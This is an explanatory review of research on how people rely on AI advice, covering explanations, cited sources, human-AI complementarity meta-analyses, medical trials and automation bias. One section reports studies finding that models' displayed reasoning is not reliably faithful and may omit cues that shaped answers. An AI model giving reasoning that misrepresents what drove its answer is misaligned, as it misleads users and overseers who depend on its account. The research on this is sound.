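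The model's workings seem to have distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, the researchers gave some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. Explanations may have helped the StarCraft players described earlier for a similar reason, since those players learned when the AI would fail and could watch for those conditions. The apartment buyers saw how the model worked, but had to realise for themselves when that would cause a mistake.

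Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it is right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which reports experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not improve their performance further.

Bansal and colleagues note that earlier experiments had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the team. Such a benefit could arise without anyone getting better at spotting errors. In the earlier example of 100 questions, only the AI was right on 24 and only the person was right on 14. If an explanation makes the person 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it is right, they gain 2.4 right answers and lose 1.4, for a net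 gain of one. But if the person and the AI each get 70 right, with independent errors, there are 21 questions that only the AI gets right and 21 that only the person gets right. The same explanation then adds 2.1 right answers and removes 2.1, leaving the person's score unchanged.

### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. According to the leading account, whether they do depends on how much effort checking takes. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who studied people solving mazes with an AI's help, describe overreliance as partly a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against its benefits.

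Finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. An explanation is less helpful when an AI diagnoses pneumonia and lists a cough, a fever and the patient's age as the features that most influenced it. The doctor can confirm all three, but a patient with bronchitis might have the same features, so she still has to make her own diagnosis to find out whether the AI's is right.

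Suppose a user needs 10 minutes to solve a problem, the AI's answer is 90% likely to be right, and a wrong answer would take 30 minutes to fix later. With a good explanation, the user can check the answer in one minute and needs to solve the problem themselves only if the check fails.

| What the user does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accepts the answer unchecked | 10% × 30 = 3 minutes |
| Solves the problem again | 10 minutes |
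| Checks the explanation | 1 + 10% × 10 = 2 minutes |

Checking is worthwhile here only if it takes less than two minutes. If the explanation takes nine minutes to verify, the user does better to accept the answer without reading it, which means accepting every wrong answer. If a wrong answer would lose the user 200 minutes, the nine-minute check is well worth making, because the user loses an average of 20 minutes by accepting the answer, compared with 10 by checking it. But solving the problem again also takes 10 minutes, so the explanation saves no time.

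A quoted source can help people check an answer, as the route through the maze does. If the chatbot quotes the sentence from a medicine leaflet that gives the dose for a four-year-old, the father can check it against the leaflet in his kitchen. But this check is less conclusive than tracing a route, because the source may be out of date or the chatbot may have quoted it out of context.

The apartment experiments suggest that people can miss an AI's mistakes even when they are easy to check. Anyone could have multiplied three bathrooms by $350,000 in a few seconds, but people first had to realise that they should check the number of bathrooms.

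### Explanations and sources from chatbots

Chatbots usually give reasons without being asked, and many also provide links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both features with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to real and relevant web pages, some with both and some with neither. The researchers prepared this material in 2024 using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity.

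The last column of the table is a calculation of what would happen if Theta were right 90% of the time and people responded to its answers the same way.

| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's accuracy | Accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
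| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, and the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with the right answers and lowering it with the wrong ones.

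Sources alone protected people best against wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the sources made people accept more wrong answers, but also more right ones. On these figures, adding the explanation raises people's accuracy if the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. Sources alone may still be better where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than accepting a right one does good.

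People seldom opened the sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time and went along with Theta's wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had links but didn't click were right 24% of the time. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect who was more careful or more doubtful. Those who clicked also took about twice as long over each question.

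Links also affected people who didn't open them. Several participants said links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had none. Judging answers by whether they have links would work poorly with a chatbot that invents its sources or attaches irrelevant ones. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

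Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. A contradiction is easy to check because the reader needs no outside knowledge. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one, and the researchers hadn't varied this deliberately, so those three questions may have differed in other ways too.

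In the experiment by Palod and colleagues with exam problems, described earlier, people had no sources to consult. Those who saw only DeepSeek R1's answer accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Those who also read an argument in its favour accepted 74% and 58%. Acceptance rose for both, but more for right answers, so the argument may have helped people slightly in telling right answers from wrong ones.

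The results don't establish that explanations made people worse at spotting errors. The researchers conclude that one-sided arguments and displayed reasoning create "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but this share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw only the answer, and between 41% and 44% in the other groups. The groups were also small, and the researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons. Showing arguments both for and against each answer looks promising, because people who saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers while still accepting more right ones than people who saw only the answer.

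Readers accepted 87% of the model's answers when they found its displayed reasoning helpful, but only 36% when they found it unhelpful. They judged more answers correctly when they found the reasoning unhelpful (67% versus 56%), because most of those answers were wrong. Muddled reasoning may therefore be a useful warning sign, which a developer could remove by having another model tidy up the reasoning.

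### Is the displayed reasoning what produced the answer?

Many chatbots show text that looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Some users take even an ordinary explanation as such a record. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses gave an at least partly accurate account of how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about LLMs firmly rejected the idea.

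The reasoning a model displays isn't reliably faithful, meaning that it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Some products show only a summary of the text the model generated before answering, and even the full text may omit something that affected the answer. Researchers have tested for such omissions by hiding a cue in the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions the cue. Earlier models didn't always mention it. According to Mayne and colleagues, newer models follow such cues less often, so researchers now learn less about them from this test. This doesn't mean that the newer models' explanations are more faithful.

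Their own experiment suggests that explanations are partly faithful. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The model's own explanation led to slightly better predictions. For the leading GPT-5 models, for example, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't provide, but most of the benefit comes from reasons that another capable model could give. The researchers reached similar conclusions about how much explanations help prediction when they used the models' step-by-step reasoning instead.

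People can't easily tell which explanations come from the process that produced the answer. In the experiment with exam problems, participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. The participants gave the same rating to only 57% of the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 had generated before answering.

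An explanation can help someone check an AI's answer even if it doesn't describe how the model produced that answer. For example, a route through a maze is correct if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, however the AI found it. But to predict the model's next answer, the reader needs to know what actually influences its answers.

Suppose the chatbot tells the father that it worked out the dose from his child's weight. He can check the dose by multiplying the weight by the amount per kilogram on the leaflet, whether or not the chatbot calculated it that way. But if he expects the chatbot to adjust the dose for a lighter child of the same age, he is relying on the explanation being faithful. If the chatbot actually used age, it could give the same dose for both children.

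## When do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

A father who checks every dose his chatbot recommends may do no better than if he had followed it, because checking can lead him to reject right answers as well as correct mistakes. To find out whether people add anything, researchers compare how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone and how well the two do together.

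Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than alone. Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. A clinic that has to keep its doctors and is deciding whether to buy them an AI needs to know whether to expect augmentation, while a company that could give the whole job to the AI needs to know whether to expect complementarity.

### What 106 experiments found

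*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and includes only experiments that reported how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together.

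Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error rates or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average with AI − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and the full formula also corrects for small samples. For augmentation, the baseline is people alone. For complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call human-AI synergy, the baseline is whichever did better on average in that experiment, people alone or the AI alone.

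| People with AI compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

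AI clearly helped people. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size (g) of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. But on average, people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

In the decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in the creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks. The average gain in those tasks may be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea for an image and leave the AI to fill in the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

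Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Results varied greatly, and almost none of that variation came from sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in any particular workplace.

### Fake reviews and birds

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. These are the shares of right answers for two of them:

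| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People and the AI together did better than people alone on both the hotel reviews and the birds (augmentation), but they did better than either alone only on the birds (complementarity). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

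The figures fit this idea. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78% of the hotel reviews and used their own judgement on the rest would expect to score 69%. The participants may have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they didn't need any to get this result. Mixing the two sets of answers at random can never beat the better set, so nobody could reach 90% on the birds that way, and the people looking at birds must have recognised some of the AI's mistakes.

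But the split between tasks that people do better and tasks that AI does better comes partly from the test for complementarity, which requires people and AI together to beat whichever does better alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied. If they are better than the AI, they can match the better score by ignoring the AI, and any useful help from it is a gain. If the AI is better, people who ignore it fall well short. The AI helped people more with hotel reviews, where they gained 14 percentage points, than with birds, where they gained 9. They still failed the test on hotel reviews because they had to beat the AI's score, which was higher than their own.

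### What the referees said

Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' comments and the replies in its *Peer Review Information*. One referee objected that people are kept involved in decisions about bail or X-rays because an AI may make rare but serious errors, especially in unusual cases, not because of average performance. The referee wrote that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system.

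Vaccaro and colleagues replied that augmentation is a useful measure where a person has to stay involved. They also added a passage recommending that future researchers weigh errors by severity. This is good advice, but it doesn't answer the objection, because their own results are still averages that mostly treat harmless and disastrous errors alike.

Another referee questioned the term "weak synergy", which Vaccaro and colleagues had used for an improvement over people alone. The referee pointed out that a strong AI can improve a weaker person's performance without any improvement in its own, and that one could say the same of Google or Word. The researchers renamed it "augmentation". A further referee noted that better performance can conflict with human values, and the researchers added this as a reason why some decisions may need a person.

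The referee who raised the issue of rare errors also predicted that, as AI improved, people working with AI would rarely do better on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The referee still saw value in collaboration because people could protect against the worst mistakes.

### What has changed since 2023

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis came before chatbots were in wide use. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the numbers for a successor limited to generative AI. By October 2026, the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, nearly all of them new.

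The results for generative AI follow much the same pattern. People using it did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with an average g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight unusual experiments.

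This doesn't show that collaboration is getting worse. The two meta-analyses' intervals overlap, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022 and 2023 studies in the original meta-analysis showed no overall effect. The newer figures also depend on AI agents having read the papers correctly. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different developer agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude papers based on their full text.

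The newer analysis gives less reason to expect a special advantage from combining people and AI in creative work. Working alone, people and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, but AI was clearly better at decisions. Explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with greater augmentation in the newer one. People may simply have followed a stronger AI more often, without getting better at spotting its errors.

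Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the original data. They went back to the 74 papers and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. Complementarity was higher with this ground-truth feedback, especially when people also saw explanations:

| | Average g | 95% credible interval |
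|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The difference makes sense, because people who learn the outcome can find out which explanations go with wrong answers. But the first row rests on only 24 results, and no experiment varied feedback alone, so the ones that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The analysis does show how little anyone knows about people who have had time to learn. A typical participant had no practice and judged about 30 cases in one session, while a radiologist may use the same system for years.

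### Where the gain gets lost

When people using an AI do worse than the AI alone, they may have ignored good advice, accepted bad advice or never given the AI the information it needed. These problems need different remedies, and an average score doesn't show which of them occurred.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, traced the losses unusually well. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to read medical scenarios and imagine them happening at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

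When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was significantly better than these people at naming conditions and about as good at choosing what to do. The study therefore found neither augmentation nor complementarity.

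Much of the loss happened before the models had given any good advice. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, versus 95% when the models received the scenarios directly. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also sometimes misread what people wrote. Two people described symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

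An even larger loss came afterwards. A relevant condition was mentioned in 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one. People seem to have neglected good advice mainly because they could hardly tell it from the bad advice next to it, rather than out of stubbornness. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions people listed in the end, 39% were right, which is only slightly more.

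All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. A higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show that, because exam questions poorly predicted how well people did with these models. Tests in which another LLM played the patient were also poor predictors.

Professionals seem to lose more of the gain by ignoring good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without an LLM built into their records system. The trial ran from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. The LLM analyzed the officers' notes during the consultation and raised a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful.

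Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts thought only 28.4% of the officers' responses were justified.

The officers with the LLM wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated somewhat lower odds of failure with the LLM, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They conclude any benefit is probably modest, between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. With so few failures to prevent, even perfect use of the alerts might not have made a visible difference. The trial also had no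 group in which the LLM decided alone, so it could test augmentation but not complementarity.

Experiments with doctors that also tested the AI alone have tended to find that the two together do no better than the better of the two alone. Bean and colleagues describe one in which doctors with an LLM were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without it, and both were worse than the LLM. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after they did, but doctors with AI still didn't clearly beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also cites two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with LLMs did better than clinicians without them on several measures, although the effects varied a great deal and the risk of bias was substantial.

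The average effect of AI assistance can be hard to interpret. Bean and colleagues mention a study in which AI assistance didn't make radiologists any better at reading chest X-rays, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists did with or without its help. The radiologists might have ignored the AI, or they might have gained from its good advice and lost as much from its bad advice. Bernstein and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI outputs led radiologists to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

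Consultants and programmers must also work out which tasks to give an AI. In a field experiment first reported in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had consultants use GPT-4 for tasks within its abilities and for tasks beyond them. GPT-4 is long out of date, but *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) still cites the experiment as evidence that AI can make people's work worse when a task is beyond its abilities or when they misjudge what it can do. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, yet afterwards the developers still believed they had saved time. Today's tools may well save time, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is harder to dismiss because they had just done the work.

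### Why a better AI can make the results worse

As an AI improves, people have fewer chances to correct it. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, an AI that was right on 80 left 14 that only the person got right. If the AI were right on 98, that number would fall to 1.4 on average. Even a person who corrected all of those errors would do worse than the AI alone if they also rejected more than about one in 20 of the right answers that contradicted their own.

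This makes complementarity harder to reach, but it needn't make the combined result worse. Qi and Wang describe how that can happen too. In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours, C. Each project takes a set time to prepare, t₀. The AI then attempts it, and the worker spends time t reviewing and correcting the result. If the AI fails with probability q, then:

chance that a project succeeds = 1 − q × e^(−t)

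successful projects = (1 − q × e^(−t)) × C ÷ (t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. As the AI improves, the worker should review less and take on more projects. If the worker knows how good the AI is, these improvements never reduce their total output.

In the model, a worker who overestimates the AI thinks it improves with scale faster than it does. The table shows what happens with 100 hours, one hour of preparation per project, and a worker who believes the AI improves twice as fast as it does. This worker takes the AI's chance of failure to be the square of the true chance.

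| AI's actual success rate | What the worker believes | Hours of review per project | Successful projects | Successful projects if the worker judged the AI correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.15 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.83 | 33.2 | 33.4 |
| 20% | 36% | 0.45 | 33.8 | 35.6 |
| 30% | 51% | 0 | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| 40% | 64% | 0 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| 50% | 75% | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 20% to 30%, the worker stops reviewing its work. They now finish 100 projects instead of 69, but only 30 succeed, fewer than before and fewer than without AI. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. It disappears once the AI is good enough that nobody needs to review its work. It also doesn't affect workers who underestimate the AI. They review too much and gain less than they could from each improvement, but a better AI never makes their results worse.

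The firm can lose more than the worker, because it pays for the AI on every project, including the ones that fail. Qi and Wang mention reports of companies that judge employees partly by how much they use AI, which would push people towards this mistake.

Qi and Wang don't test this theory on data. It holds only if people misjudge the AI badly and go on doing so as it improves. They suggest this could happen because new versions appear before people have learned the limits of the old ones, and because someone who overrides an AI often never finds out whether it was right. But a worker who saw 70% of their projects fail would surely notice, so the paradox seems more likely where failures take months to show up, as with a hidden fault in software or a missed diagnosis.

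### Should the person be removed?

If the AI is better alone, it seems the person should be removed. Vaccaro and colleagues partly agree, writing that on the measures in the 2024 experiments, it would on average have been better to use either the person or the AI alone. For a website that only wants to label hotel reviews and considers all errors equally bad, removing the person would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73%.

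But removing the person isn't always possible. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the model working alone read a complete account that doctors had written. Someone who falls ill at home has no such account. They have to notice their own symptoms and decide which to mention, and without them the model would have nothing to read. The 94.9% measures how well the model could do with perfect information, so a clinic couldn't achieve it by removing patients from the process.

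The case for keeping a person to check an AI's decisions is also stronger when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, five of them severe. With a person checking, there are 150 errors, but only one is severe. The AI alone is more accurate, yet the person is worth keeping if a severe error does more than 13.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one. This benefit depends on the person noticing four severe errors in 10,000 cases, which is difficult, and the meta-analyses don't measure how often people manage it.

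People may also hope to do better than an AI in cases unlike any it was trained or tested on, but the evidence that they can is weaker than one might expect. *Confirmation bias* reports that Liu and colleagues tested this in 2021 on three difficult tasks, and that people with AI did no better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases. Three tasks are too few to settle the question, and the AI systems were much older than today's. Still, a case that is unfamiliar to the AI may be just as unfamiliar to the person.

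Whether a person and an AI decide better together probably depends more on what the person knows than on how unusual the case is. A clinical officer can see that a child is limp and drowsy even if the notes mention only a fever. An AI that reads only the notes can't detect this, however well it does on written cases. A second doctor who reads the same notes might miss it too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where people and AI may draw on the same literature and data and so make the same mistakes.

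A hotel guest whose honest review disappears, or a patient who receives the wrong drug, should also be able to hold somebody responsible. Courts already expect this. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Qi and Wang cite, a court penalised a lawyer for filing citations that an AI had invented, but his involvement hadn't stopped the error. Someone can be responsible for a decision without checking it well, and a person who approves hundreds of decisions an hour may take the blame without being able to prevent many errors. A company could instead make named people answerable for choosing the AI, testing it and hearing appeals, while the AI labels the reviews on its own.

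Firms can also divide the work, giving the AI the tasks it does better and people the rest. In *AutoAnalysis*, some division of labour went with greater augmentation and complementarity, but the evidence is still thin. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average g of 0.22 may be due to chance. The *AutoAnalysis* result could also reflect other features of the experiments that divided the work, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. And whoever divides the work has to know which parts the AI does better, or they will repeat the developers' mistake on a larger scale.

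## When does relying on AI make judgement worse?

People usually decide better with an AI than alone, but sometimes they make mistakes because of it. Researchers often attribute these mistakes to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when it is right. This can lead to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss something because the system didn't flag it.

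Suppose the father's chatbot recommends too much paracetamol for his four-year-old. If he gives that dose even though the leaflet in his hand gives a lower one, he makes an error of commission. Now suppose the dose is right, but the child has already had a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. The chatbot doesn't mention cold remedies, so the father doesn't check the remedy's packet. This error of omission is harder to catch, because there is no wrong statement for him to doubt.

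Errors of omission often come from complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable. Researchers measure complacency by comparing how many problems people notice when the system is running with how many they notice when doing the task by hand.

The classic evidence comes from aviation. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut off an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine's power after such an alert. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without it.

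Complacency can leave people worse off than if they had no AI. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 tumours alone, and an AI flags 70 of them, with its misses unrelated to hers. If she accepts its flags and searches everything else as carefully as before, she finds 24 of the other 30, or 94 in total. If she checks only the areas the AI flags, she finds 70, which is fewer than she finds alone. If the AI flagged 90, she would find more than she does alone even without searching further, but she would still miss 8 tumours that she would have found by searching the rest.

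### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Experience only partly protects professionals from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

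| Radiologists | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without AI. Right recommendations helped greatly, and wrong ones lowered accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

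Doctors treating real patients may be harder to mislead. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians had help from a chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at telling their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, so they don't seem to have been copying its assessments. But a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few patients whose diagnosis changed because of a wrong suggestion.

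### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people using chatbots often go further than automation bias and stop reasoning about the question altogether, which they call cognitive surrender. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as an accountant does with a calculator.

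They tested the idea with seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, with a short justification. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

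| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to give a wrong answer | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice.

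The 79.8% figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. The planted errors were answers that people tend to give anyway, and the group without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. Someone who had already wrongly decided that the ball costs 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot agree, would count as having surrendered. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It shows that wrong advice changed people's answers, but not whether they had stopped thinking.

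In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they got 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, because the same people received both.

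### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know an answer can often decline to give one, and may then look it up or ask an expert. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and let them leave any question unanswered. They chose questions that the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong.

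In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. With AI available, they declined only 6% and 3%. In the later experiments, among the groups with no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Because people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, the AI must have led some of them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

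One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Among people who could win or lose money, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

In an experiment with 843 people, financial incentives slightly reduced reliance on the AI. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. The last column here is 100% minus the other two.

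| Group | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At these rates, a person playing for money would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. The results were similar in a final experiment in which the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results.

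Money and feedback may have helped more in Shaw and Nave's experiment because people can check a reasoning puzzle by thinking harder, but they can't work out the colour of a turtle that way. The amounts of money were small in both experiments, so people with more to lose might behave differently.

### How accurate does the AI have to be?

Both studies deliberately included wrong advice, but it is reasonable to follow a source that is usually right. Someone who follows their satnav without checking it will sometimes take a wrong turn, but may still get lost less often than someone using a map. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

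Their follow rates can be used to estimate how good a chatbot has to be before consulting it helps. Let p be the share of questions it gets right. People who consult it are right when they follow right advice, and also when they reject wrong advice and find the answer themselves. If everyone who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer:

accuracy with the chatbot = 0.927 × p + 0.202 × (1 − p)

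When p is about 35%, this equals the 45.8% that people scored alone. If nobody who rejected wrong advice found the right answer, p would have to be about 49% to break even. The first assumption seems closer to the truth. The overall scores in Shaw and Nave's first experiment were 45.8% alone, 71.0% with correct advice and 31.5% with wrong advice. These scores include questions on which people ignored the chatbot, and they give a break-even point of 36%.

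The chatbot in the experiment was right only about half the time, but it still helped slightly. People with access to it got about 51% of the questions right overall, compared with 46% for those without it. A chatbot that was right on 90% of these questions would raise people who consulted it to about 85%, nearly twice what they scored alone.

The more accurate people are on their own, the more accurate a chatbot must be for them to break even by using it. Someone who gets 80% right alone, and follows advice at the same rates, needs a chatbot that is right at least 82% of the time. Real experts would probably reject more of the wrong advice, which would lower that figure. In the group with money and feedback, people were right 64.2% of the time alone and 63.3% with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, so it no longer helped them.

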